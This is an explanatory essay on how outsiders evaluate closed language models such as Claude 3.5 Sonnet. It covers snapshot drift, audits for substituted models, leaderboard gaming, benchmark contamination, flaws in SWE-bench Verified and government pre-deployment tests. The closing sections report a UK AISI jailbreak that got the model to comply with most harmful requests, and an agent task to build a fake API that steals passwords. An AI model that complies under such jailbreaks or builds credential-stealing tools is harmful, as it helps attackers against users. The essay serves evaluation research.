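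In the paper's first version, every number tested was prime. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply to that version, repeated the test with 500 composite numbers and found that the March snapshot called almost every number prime and the June snapshot called almost every number composite. On this account, neither snapshot could test for primes, and only the default answer had changed. The reply made a similar objection to the programming results. The newer GPT-4 had started adding explanatory text around its code, so the output would not run as it stood, and the study counted it as a failure without checking whether the code itself was correct.

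The revised paper, which is the source of the figures above, includes composite numbers and still shows a steep fall. A difference in the composites tested helps reconcile the two results. The reply removed every composite with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, and more than four in five composites in their range are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The March snapshot could identify such a number when it wrote out its steps, even if it only claimed to carry out the longer checks. So it had a modest skill that the June snapshot did not display. The study does not establish whether the June snapshot had lost the skill or merely stopped writing out the steps. The second seems more likely, which would mean that its capability had become latent, in the sense used earlier.

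James Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very hard to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse. Whether a model had lost a skill or still had it but no longer showed it made little difference to a company whose software had stopped working.

Chen and colleagues compared two versions that OpenAI had openly labelled. A host that quietly sends some requests to a cheaper model is harder to catch. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined the available detection methods and found weaknesses in all of them. Asking a model its name fails if a hidden instruction makes it give a different one. A program trained to recognise models by their style could usually tell different models apart, but did no better than chance at telling a model from a quantised copy, which stores its weights less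 precisely to save money. Comparing benchmark scores can expose a much weaker substitute, unless the host recognises the benchmark's questions and sends only those to the real model.

In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) developed a more sensitive audit. It allows for differences between honest hosts, which choose their own temperatures and system prompts. These choices shift all the replies a little, whereas occasionally substituting another model produces a few very odd replies.

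1. The auditor sends about 200 ordinary prompts to the API and collects one reply to each.
2. The auditor runs the claimed model on a separate computer and calculates how surprising that model finds each reply. For the token at position t, let $s_t$ be the surprise (minus the logarithm of the token's probability), $H_t$ the surprise the model would expect on average, and $\sigma_t^2$ its variance. The reply's score is

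$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}.$$

3. The auditor adjusts the temperature in these calculations until the scores of the whole batch centre on zero. This absorbs most of the honest differences.
4. The auditor counts the replies that still score above 3.
5. The auditor compares the count with a threshold, which comes from running the same procedure on the claimed model's own output under 16 to 19 legitimate settings. In the main tests the threshold was between five and eight replies out of 200.

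The researchers tried the audit on 26 apparently honest services that hosted the open-weight models Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. No service had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. They also simulated dishonest hosts that swapped in another model for a tenth of requests. The audit caught this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and test conditions. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took a few minutes on one graphics processor.

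The audit performed worst when the substitute was the previous release of the claimed Qwen model, served from the developer's own platform. With long replies, it detected that substitute at most 7% of the time. The closest equivalent for Claude would be serving the June snapshot under the October identifier.

No outsider could have run this audit on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because the second step requires the claimed model's weights. The table sorts the main methods by what they require.

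| Method | What the auditor needs | Could an outsider use it on Claude 3.5 Sonnet? |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model its name | API access | Yes, but a hidden instruction can defeat it |
| Recognise its style | Sample replies from a trusted source | Yes, for large differences between models |
| Compare benchmark scores | Trusted earlier scores | Yes, for large drops in performance |
| Compare the distribution of replies | Many replies from a trusted source | Yes, if the auditor trusts one host |
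| Compare token probabilities | The weights, and probabilities from the API | No |
| API-TAIL | The weights | No |
| Secure hardware that certifies which model is running | The host's cooperation | No |

The methods in the upper rows need something to compare against. An outsider could have checked whether Amazon or a reseller was serving the same model as Anthropic's own API, or compared this month's replies with last month's. Neither comparison would have revealed a substitution that Anthropic had made from the beginning. None of these papers accuses Anthropic of making such a substitution.

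A developer could make its model easier to audit without publishing the weights. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a trusted auditor first prepare a secret pattern of word choices for each model. The model follows its pattern in the short summary of its reasoning that accompanies an answer, and the auditor can later check for the pattern using only the summary. The method requires the provider's help at the start and verifies only the summary, so another model could still have written the answer. It would have needed adapting for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did not supply such summaries.

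### What retirement does to replication

Since October 2025, nobody has been able to repeat an outside test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet through Anthropic's API. Critics now have to rely on the records testers saved. They can still make the paired comparison of the two SWE-bench entries because both teams' results for each problem are public. Epoch AI publishes the model's full replies for many of its own runs, so critics can also check whether a strict grader rejected correct answers. But they can no longer find out whether another prompt would have closed the ten-point gap on GPQA Diamond.

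Another model with similar scores is a poor substitute for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, found that models with comparable accuracy on two reasoning tests disagreed on 16 to 66% of the questions. They also repeated published studies in education and political science that had used a language model to label data. Switching the model could change the estimated effect by more than 80%, and in some cases reversed its sign. If somebody doubts a study that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for its labels, repeating it with another model may not show whether the original result was right.

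In 2023, before Claude 3.5 Sonnet existed, the computational linguist Anna Rogers argued in *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines* that reviewers should not require researchers to compare their methods with a closed model. A baseline is the existing system that a new method has to beat. A comparison with a model is hard to interpret if outsiders do not know what it was trained on and its owner can change or withdraw it. Alexis Palmer, Noah Smith and Arthur Spirling argued soon afterwards that academics who use a proprietary model should have to justify the choice explicitly.

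The usual reply is that the closed models were the ones worth studying. *clembench* (Chalamalasetti, Götze and colleagues, 2023) gives both sides of the argument. The researchers had models play five simple word and picture games and scored them out of 100 for following the rules and playing well. GPT-4 scored 59 and an early Claude 37, while the best of the four open-weight models scored 4. The researchers called the use of closed models "less than ideal" and admitted that they could offer later readers only the test date and version name. But at the time, only closed models could reliably follow the rules of the games.

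Each position is right for a different kind of research. A study of what AI could do in 2024 had to include models like Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because testing only open-weight models would have given too low an answer. A researcher who needs the model to stay the same, for instance to label the same survey responses again in ten years, should accept a somewhat weaker one whose weights can be stored. A closed baseline justifies a lot of inconvenience when closed models lead by as much as they do in clembench, but not when they lead by only a few points.

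### Rankings by popular vote

Benchmarks have answer keys, but many everyday requests do not. Chatbot Arena, a website that university researchers started in 2023 and that a company called LMArena later ran, lets the public be the judge. A visitor types any prompt, sees replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the gap between their ratings R:

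$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

A few days after Claude 3.5 Sonnet's release in June 2024, the organisers announced that it had entered the ranking second overall, behind GPT-4o, and first for coding and for hard prompts. Later that summer they published a version that corrected for the length and formatting of replies. Claude rose in it, which suggests that some rivals had led partly because their replies were longer or more heavily formatted. But the ranking, like the chat comparisons by Anthropic's own raters, shows little about a model's skill at long tasks with tools.

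The most serious criticism came from Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They analysed two million votes on 243 models from 42 developers, mostly from January 2024 to April 2025, and found that the site let some companies test many unreleased variants in private and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. The site had also silently dropped 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired.

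The lead researchers worked at Cohere, which has models on the site and felt the site showed them to visitors too rarely. They disclosed this and that they had submitted private variants themselves as part of the study.

Private testing can inflate a rating in two ways, one of which is luck. If a company submits several equally good variants and keeps the one with the highest measured rating, that rating will on average be too high, by about 1.9 standard errors for 20 variants and 2.0 for 27. The inflation in points depends on the size of the standard error. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a rebuttal, attacked a simulation in which testing 20 variants raised a rating by 100 points. A gain that large requires the ratings to have a standard deviation of more than 50 points, and the rebuttal argued that the researchers had simply chosen a large spread. In its own simulation, which used the site's real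 rating method, the effect was negligible even with 50 identical variants.

LMArena's main answer, in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, was that any bias from luck disappears quickly as new votes come in after release. The company promised to state openly that every developer may test variants. If a developer had tested more than ten at once, LMArena would mark the model's rating as provisional until it had received 2,000 fresh votes. It had already released its ranking code and much of its data so that others could check the calculations. It also told critics that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Willison objected that this missed the point, because a company could still try dozens of models, keep the one that scored best and leave the other scores unpublished.

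LMArena has the stronger argument about luck, since new votes correct a rating that was too high by chance. But they don't correct a rating that is high because a developer found or trained a variant that suits the site's visitors. Such a variant keeps winning votes, so its rating stays high, though it may be no better at anything else. Singh and colleagues tested how much a developer could gain this way by training a model on different mixtures of data. When the share of data from the site rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from the site's prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The experiment shows that the data could help a developer climb the ranking, but not that any particular company used them this way.

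Singh and colleagues named Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon as the companies that benefited most from private testing. Anthropic was not among them, so the practice is more likely to have lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ranking than raised it. Nobody can say by how many places, because the ratings of the rejected variants were never published.

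## Whether a closed model has already seen the test

A benchmark score is evidence of skill only if the model had to work out the answers. Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. A contaminated model may recall some of the answers and so score higher than it would on new questions of the same kind.

Recall can help a model even when it doesn't supply the whole answer. One task in SWE-bench Verified comes from Django, a popular framework for building websites. Its hidden tests require a setting called "edit_only", which the problem description does not explicitly ask for, so a programmer with only the description would have little reason to add it. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), GPT-5.2's reasoning included the remark that Django had "maybe added" this setting in version 4.1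 or 4.2, and the model then implemented it.

Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024), in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, define the problem formally. Let $D_M$ be the training data of a model M, and let b(x, x′) equal 1 if two pieces of text count as the same. The model has seen a test item x if

$$\exists\, x' \in D_M \ \text{ such that } \ b(x, x') = 1.$$

A strict definition of contamination counts only exact copies of test questions, while a looser one also counts paraphrases, which can help a model just as much and are harder to trace.

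Anyone who has a model's training data can search it for the test. In Fu and colleagues' survey of 50 papers, this is the only approach that needs no assumption about how models behave. When Fu and colleagues checked the top ten models on a public leaderboard in October 2024, none had disclosed its training data. Everyone outside the companies has to infer contamination from a model's behaviour, using methods that together rest on eight assumptions, six of which can fail.

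### Testing a model's memory

The most direct test is to give the model the beginning of a test item and ask it to continue, which requires only API access. If the model reproduces a long, distinctive passage word for word, it has almost certainly seen it. But models tend to recite only text that appeared repeatedly in their training data, so a model that recites nothing may still have seen the test.

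Researchers have therefore developed statistical membership tests, which look for fainter signs that a passage was in the training data. They usually measure a test's accuracy by its AUC, the chance that it scores a passage from the training data higher than one from outside it. A perfect test has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

In *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, Janicki, Kanoulas and colleagues (2026) tried four black-box membership tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and five other models. They used passages from scientific papers and Wikipedia articles. The passages from 2020 had probably been in the training data, while those from November 2024 or later could not have been, because Claude's training cutoff was April 2024. On Claude, the tests' AUCs ranged from 0.50, which is chance, to 0.56.

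One of the tests shows why they did so badly. It gives the model an original passage and three paraphrases, and counts the passage as seen if the model picks the original. But a capable model can often recognise an author's own wording without having read it before. With the scientific papers, Claude picked the original for 92% of the old passages and 82% of the new ones. At those rates, if half of a collection had been in the training data, only about 53% of the passages the test flagged would actually have been in it.

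Claude did show one possible sign of memorization. When the researchers blanked out all the names in a passage, it restored 46% of them in the old papers and 36% in the new ones, the largest gap of the six models. But the new papers mention people and methods that became known after the cutoff, which would make their names harder to guess even if Claude had read none of the papers. The researchers also had to assume that the old passages were in Anthropic's training data, because they could not check.

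Better labels don't make the method reliable. Fu and colleagues tested models whose training data are public and got AUCs close to 0.5 for text from the main phase of training. They had more success with fine-tuning data, where one test reached 0.99 on one dataset.

Testers who can see the probabilities a model assigns to each token can use a stronger method, which Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025) describe in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*. It tests a whole dataset at once. The tester measures the probability the model assigns to each item, then measures it again with another item from the same dataset placed first as an example. The example usually makes unfamiliar material more probable, but tends to make memorised material less so. The contamination score is the share of items that become less probable with the example. On models with known training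 data, this score separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 0.999.

Some of that accuracy could come from the choice of datasets, because the unseen ones were newer and often of a different kind. Fu and colleagues found that such differences can determine a membership test's result whether or not the model has seen the text. But when Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned models on a dataset, its score always rose above 90%, which the choice of datasets cannot explain. A high score can also result from training on very similar material, so it does not prove that the test itself leaked. Outsiders could not have used the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because Anthropic's API did not return token probabilities.

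### A fresh copy of an old test

Knowing whether contamination has inflated a score is often more useful than knowing whether it has happened. One way to find out is to write new questions that closely match the old ones and compare the model's scores on the two sets. This also requires only API access, but it is expensive.

The company Scale AI spent about $180,000 on such a test, GSM1k, which Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. GSM1k imitates GSM8K, the public set of school mathematics problems. People wrote the new problems without help from language models, after seeing three GSM8K examples of the required difficulty. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the researchers discarded any problem whose two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the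 checks, and the researchers kept the 1,205 whose answers best matched GSM8K's in size.

Two experiments with people tested whether GSM1k was a fair copy of GSM8K. In one, people who saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the GSM1k problem 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In the other, a different group solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 GSM1k problems in fifteen minutes, so GSM1k may be slightly easier.

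| Model | GSM8K (public) | GSM1k (new) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024) | 89.5% | 89.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 78.5% | 77.6% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 71.9% | 73.5% |
| Mistral Medium | 79.0% | 75.5% |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% |
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% |

The best models did about equally well on both tests, and the differences for the Claude models were small enough to be due to chance. Most of the large drops were in smaller models, and almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems. Even these models could do some arithmetic. Phi-2 solved half of the new problems, which it could not have seen.

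The equal scores do not show that the leading models had never seen GSM8K. Their developers may have filtered it out, or the models may have become so good at school arithmetic that having seen the answers made no difference. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and it seems unlikely that the company protected only its largest model from contamination. They also note that a score can be inflated without any leak, for instance if a developer trains on similar problems or releases the version of a model that does best on the benchmark.

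The results don't include Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the researchers were still querying models three weeks after its release. The Claude 3 results make it less likely that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's GSM8K score was inflated. They are weak evidence about its coding scores, because memorized answers add nothing for a model that has mastered school arithmetic but could greatly help one that fails half of its coding tasks.

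### Questions newer than the model

Testers don't need to build a matched copy if they use questions that appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff. None of the four public benchmarks used earlier to compare the two snapshots is that recent. HumanEval dates from 2021, GPQA and SWE-bench date from 2023, and students took the 2024 AIME early that year, before the April cutoff.

Newer questions may also be harder. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified but only 17.3% of 110 similar tasks that appeared after its release. Memory and harder tasks could each explain some of that gap of almost 30 points, and it's impossible to tell from the two scores alone how much each contributed. Of the earlier studies that Fu and colleagues review, two found that OpenAI's models did much better on benchmarks older than the model, even after allowing for difficulty, but another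 found that models do not necessarily do worse on newer programming tests. Outsiders also have to rely on the developer for the model's training cutoff date.

### The rise and retirement of SWE-bench Verified

The original SWE-bench came out in 2023 with 2,294 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Many were unfair, because the description was too vague for a solver to know what a fix should do or because the tests rejected good fixes. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers on each, and in August it published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. Developers soon made it the standard test of programming agents. By early 2026, progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

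To find out why, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one, and another team checked every flaw they reported. The audit found that 59.4% of these problems, or 82, had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions:

- 49 had tests that demanded details a correct fix need not have. One required a function named "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the description.
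- 26 had tests for features that the description did not mention. One description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- 7 had other flaws.

OpenAI judged these problems extremely difficult or impossible for even the most capable solver to complete as written. They make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model without prior knowledge of the tests should struggle to score much above 84%. This makes it hard to interpret Claude Sonnet 5's average of 85.2%, which Anthropic reported four months after the audit. The model may have solved some flawed problems by luck or good guesses, or it may have remembered what the tests required.

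OpenAI found signs of the latter in its own GPT-5.2, which had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. It then tested whether GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could recall the tasks. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, the original fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to try to elicit details from the model being tested. Other models judged how much that model had revealed and whether GPT-5 had given it the answer. All three models reproduced exact details of some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that one fix had changed and quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a fix from little more than the task's identification number.

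These examples are convincing, but OpenAI did not say how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall. It stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same. Anthropic was still reporting them in June 2026.

A model's ability to recall a problem when questioned does not show that it relies on memory when it works normally. In a small study, *Cross-Context Verification*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 solve nine of the problems in five separate sessions each. On two Django problems, it wrote the same fix all five times in about five seconds, without first analysing the problem or seeing the project's code. It was probably working from memory, although one of the fixes only changes the end of a text pattern, so the model might have written the same fix each time without remembering it. On the problem whose comment Claude Opus 4.5 had quoted, Opus 4.6 analysed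 the code and wrote varying fixes that did not closely resemble the original.

Other researchers have tried to measure how much of the benchmark score depends on memory. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave models a problem description and asked which file contained the bug, without showing them the project. The best accuracy they report is 76%. File names are often easy to guess, so this figure needs a comparison. Song cites the same study's figure for files from outside the benchmark, which is at most 53%. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) similarly compares two Claude models' performance on the benchmark with their performance on two other collections of bugs.

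In the most informative experiment, *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised the projects. They reworded the problem descriptions, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote parts of it, without changing what the programs did. For example, Django's "QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite".

| Model | Original projects | Disguised projects |
|---|---|---|
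| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 problems only) | 56.7% | 42.3% |

The Gemini result probably overstates the effect, because Gemini was tested on the 300 problems with the strongest evidence of a leak. Rewording the descriptions made almost no difference, while renaming alone lowered the other three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points. Most of the models' extra steps involved navigating the code. In one Django task, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same fix.

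Chen and colleagues used the 110 newer tasks to test whether the disguise simply makes any task harder. GPT-5.4-mini scored 17.3% with or without it, which supports their view that the model had relied on familiar names. But the sample is small. The model solved only 19 of these tasks, and a drop in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have meant solving only four or five fewer.

Familiarity with a project is also different from having seen the answers. A programmer who has used Django for years will fix bugs in it faster than a newcomer, and that isn't cheating. A company that wants help with Django can reasonably rely on the original scores, but one with private code that no model has seen should pay more attention to the scores on the disguised tests.

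### What this implies for the 49.0%

The October snapshot solved 245 of the 500 problems, or 49.0%. The fixes for all 500 had been on the public internet for months before the April 2024 cutoff, so the model had very probably seen some of them. No one knows how many it had seen, or whether that affected its score. OpenAI ran its recall test only on later models, and outsiders can no longer run it on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

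If disguising the projects had lowered the October snapshot's score as much as it lowered the scores of the three models tested on all 500 problems, the snapshot would have scored between 38% and 43%. This is only an illustration, because those models are newer and their training data may contain many more copies and discussions of the benchmark. Familiarity with the projects may have inflated the snapshot's score, but the flawed tests lowered it by rejecting some correct fixes. Its success rate on fair, unfamiliar problems could therefore be higher or lower than 49.0%.

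Anthropic's internal coding test does not settle the matter, because the model could also have seen the open-source changes behind its problems.

Contamination is less of a problem for comparing the snapshots than for interpreting the score itself. Both snapshots have the same stated cutoff, so they were probably trained on much the same public code, and contamination is unlikely to explain most of the 15.6-point gain from June to October. It could explain some of the gain if Anthropic used similar problems in the additional training for the upgrade. Contamination is even less of a problem for comparing Anthropic's scaffold with OpenHands, because both used the same model.

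### Who may see a private test

A held-out test, whose questions stay hidden from the public and developers, would avoid most of these problems. The UK government's AI institute has compared models' results on public and private tasks. But testing a closed model means sending the questions to its developer's computers. The GSM1k researchers had to do this, and said they believed companies do not usually train on such data. As a precaution, they left a few problems out of the test so they could check later for a leak.

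The owner of a private test must also decide whether to show it to anyone. In January 2025, this question led to a dispute over FrontierMath, a collection of very hard original mathematics problems that Epoch AI had commissioned from mathematicians. In December 2024, OpenAI had announced that o3 solved about a quarter of the problems, while earlier models had solved no more than 2%. Epoch AI did not disclose until then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known.

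Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI then acknowledged that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions, apart from a hold-out set. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch AI's contract prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of the o3 announcement, and Besiroglu conceded that Epoch AI should have pushed harder to be open with its contributors.

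There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke its promise. But a developer can benefit from seeing a test without training on it, for example by using the problems to choose between versions of a model. In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 and scored it at about 10%. This lower score does not show that the first was inflated, because OpenAI may have given the model more computing time in its own test, and the two tests used different sets of problems. A better check would be to compare one model's scores on the problems OpenAI had seen and on the hold-out set, using the same settings and problems of similar difficulty.

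## Tests by government institutes and METR

The US and UK governments' AI Safety Institutes (US AISI and UK AISI) tested the October snapshot of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. METR, a nonprofit tester, evaluated both snapshots. Unlike most customers, these testers had private tasks, early access and specialists who could read through a failed attempt to find out what went wrong. But they had little time with the model.

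### How the institutes worked

The institutes gave Anthropic their findings before the release on October 22, 2024, and published them four weeks later. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* summarizes the findings, and a technical report gives the methods and most of the numbers. Each institute ran its own tests, which together covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards against misuse. For comparison, they also tested the June snapshot, GPT-4o and, in some areas, o1-preview.

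In the technical report, US AISI and UK AISI describe the simple agent they used for most of the work:

1. The testing program sends the model the task, a description of its tools and a record of every step so far.
2. The model reasons in writing and proposes an action, such as a command to run.
3. The program runs the command on an isolated virtual machine and adds the result to the record.
4. The cycle repeats until the model submits an answer or runs out of steps.

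Before the real tests, staff ran the agent on separate development tasks, read the logs, and changed prompts and tools that were limiting the model's performance. Using separate tasks reduces the risk of tuning the agent to the test. The separation was not perfect, because some faults appeared only in the full run. UK AISI, for instance, repaired a Python tool that kept timing out. It also gave credit for correct answers that the agent had submitted in the wrong format because the prompt was ambiguous.

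These repairs removed some false failures, but others probably remained. The UK hacking tests used a single agent design. US AISI and UK AISI both spent far less on each task than a human worker would have cost, and they expected users to find techniques that their own staff had missed.

The table gives the main results for the two snapshots and GPT-4o.

| Test | Size | October snapshot | June snapshot | GPT-4o |
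|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK hacking tasks, easier level (pass@10) | 29 tasks | 90% | 82% | 52% |
| UK hacking tasks, harder level (pass@10) | 14 tasks | 36% | 29% | 0% |
| US hacking tasks, Cybench (average success) | 40 tasks, 10 attempts each | 26.5% | 25.3% | 19.0% |
| US machine-learning tasks (score relative to the best human result) | 9 tasks, 5 attempts each | 57.3% | 46.2% | 22.5% |
| UK software engineering | 6 groups of tasks | 66% | 64% | 48% |
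| UK general reasoning | 6 groups of tasks | 47% | 29% | 35% |

### Hacking tasks

Both institutes used "capture the flag" challenges, in which the agent must break into a computer system and find a hidden string of text called the flag. A program can grade such a task by checking whether the agent submitted the right string.

UK AISI had 47 challenges, 15 from a public competition and 32 it had developed privately. Experts rated the skill each one required. The easier level in the table, "technical non-expert", means someone like a software engineer who knows little about security. The harder level, "cybersecurity apprentice", means someone with one to three years of professional experience. Few tasks were harder than that, and none reached the levels UK AISI reserved for nation-state hackers.

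The official summary compares the October snapshot's 36% on apprentice tasks with 29% for the best of the other models, which is five of 14 tasks against four. The standard error of the 36% is about 13 percentage points, so the one-task lead is no evidence that the upgrade was better at hacking. The gap to GPT-4o, which solved none of the tasks, is much harder to explain by chance.

US AISI used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from four professional-level competitions. It gave every model ten attempts at each challenge, with up to 100 messages per attempt. The October snapshot's average success rate was 0.265, with a standard error of 0.066, and the June snapshot's was 0.253, with a standard error of 0.064. If the two results were independent, the October lead measured in standard errors would be

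$$\frac{0.265 - 0.253}{\sqrt{0.066^2 + 0.064^2}} \approx \frac{0.012}{0.092} \approx 0.13.$$

A lead that small doesn't show which model is better. US AISI also published the success rates for each task, which allows Miller's more precise paired comparison. The snapshots' success rates differed on only eight of the 40 tasks, with October ahead on five and June on three. Pairing cuts the standard error of the difference from 9.2 points to about 1.5, but October's lead of just over one point is still smaller than that.

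The models' ranking even depends on the measure. The October snapshot solved 13 tasks at least once in ten attempts, while the June snapshot and o1-preview each solved 14. These results suggest that the two snapshots were about equally good at these challenges with this agent, although Anthropic's scores for them on SWE-bench Verified differed by more than fifteen points.

Cybench also records how long the first human team took to solve each challenge in competition. No model solved any of the 16 challenges that took the fastest team more than 75 minutes. Longer runs would probably not have changed this much, since cutting the limit from 100 messages to 50 lowered the October snapshot's success rate by less than a percentage point. A better agent or many more attempts could still have improved the results.

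UK AISI also tested how much help the October snapshot needed on three tasks it had failed. Specialists gave it hints about the solution or stepped in during the run to correct it.

- One task required exploiting three security flaws. The model consistently found two of them, but even with hints it could not exploit the third, which involved cryptography.
- On an apprentice task about forging a website's login cookie, it failed to write a working attack even after the specialists gave it the right strategy and an outline of the code.
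- On a task about misdirecting a network's traffic, it found all the devices and made a correct plan but could not carry it out.

These three cases are better evidence of what the model can't do than the automated scores are. Without help, the model could fail because it misunderstood the prompt or lacked an idea, and the specialists clarified the prompts and supplied ideas. But they tried this on only three tasks, and their success would still have depended on giving the right kind of help.

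### Old tasks and private ones

The 32 private tasks offered a check on contamination, and UK AISI found slightly lower performance on them. Either contamination or greater difficulty could explain the gap. The public and private sets tested different mixes of skills, both were small, and the experts who rated the difficulty knew which tasks were private.

UK AISI concluded that the comparison was highly uncertain but gave some evidence that contamination did not explain its broad findings. The cautious part of that conclusion is easier to defend, because a small fall in performance on the private tasks reveals very little about contamination. A large fall would have been alarming, and its absence shows that the model had some hacking skill of its own.

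### Biology with and without tools

US AISI tested the model on biology with LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. It used five of the eight categories: 600 questions on DNA and protein sequences, 33 on cloning (copying and recombining pieces of DNA), 108 on laboratory procedures, 181 on figures from papers and 244 on tables. The human baseline came from people with PhD-level expertise who had already answered the questions.

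Those experts could use software for the sequence and cloning questions, so US AISI let the models run Python with packages for biological work on those two categories. It first did several trial runs to remove common errors. On sequences, the October snapshot did slightly better than the experts with the packages but clearly worse without them.

The tools had no clear effect on the model's cloning score. But a score on 33 questions can have a standard error of almost nine percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a moderate improvement. The model remained well below the experts on cloning, procedures and figures, and roughly matched them on tables.

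The comparison with people is approximate because US AISI made the models answer every question, while the experts could decline. For each question an expert declined, US AISI gave credit equal to the probability of guessing correctly. Multiple-choice questions also let a model eliminate wrong answers without knowing the right one. US AISI asked the model no questions specifically about weapons. It suggested that trials in which people carry out laboratory work with a model's help would be better evidence of practical danger.

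UK AISI also tested biology, but the two institutes wrote that UK AISI was not publishing those findings "at this time". There can be good reasons to withhold details about which dangerous tasks a model can help with, since they might be useful to people who want to cause harm. The public can read only US AISI's biology results, which came from a public benchmark on ordinary research. Anthropic received the institutes' initial findings before release, so it may know considerably more.

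### Machine learning and software

In US AISI's machine-learning test, MLAgentBench, an agent starts with a working but mediocre solution to a problem and has to improve it. One task is to recognise sea creatures in underwater photographs. A score of 0% means no improvement on the starting point, and 100% means matching the best human result or, where there was none, the highest possible score. US AISI dropped four of the 13 tasks because they came with too little starting code, and it expanded the instructions for the rest.

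The October snapshot averaged 57.3% and the June snapshot 46.2% (the official summary gives 48% for the best comparison model). US AISI did not consider the lead statistically significant. The October snapshot did much better at classifying small images, for example, but much worse at making a language model run faster, where it scored 9.9% against June's 46.9%. With only nine tasks, a few differences this large largely determine the average.

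UK AISI's software results are also fragile because the overall scores, 66% for October and 64% for June, weight each group of tasks equally, however many attempts it contains. In one group, with 1,000 recorded attempts, the agent had tools that might be faulty, and October led by 72% to 61%. In another, with only 20 attempts, the agent had to build a fake copy of Anthropic's API that steals users' passwords for the service, and June led by 50% to 20%. Leaving out the 20-attempt group would increase October's overall lead from about two points to nine.

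On general reasoning, which included web research and interpreting data, the October snapshot scored 18 points higher than the June one and did better in all six groups. The longest machine-learning tasks were mostly too hard for both snapshots. On one, which involved removing duplicates from a million sentence pairs, UK AISI's staff noticed that the October snapshot tried a wider range of solutions than the other models but never tested its programs on a small sample of the data first. They also warned that some of the failures recorded in this part of the evaluation may have been technical faults.

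### Jailbreaks, and what the results were for

The last set of tests checked the model's safeguards against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. A jailbreak that UK AISI had developed for the June snapshot got the October snapshot to comply with 77.8% of a set of harmful requests on the first attempt and 97.8% within five attempts. UK AISI concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person, as other researchers had found for other public models.

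The jailbreak barely changed the model's accuracy on hard science questions, which was 60.6% without it and 60.1% with it. A jailbreak like this can therefore help an outside tester measure dangerous skills when the model would otherwise refuse the request. A version of the model without safety training would be a better tool, since a jailbreak might work on one kind of request and fail on another.

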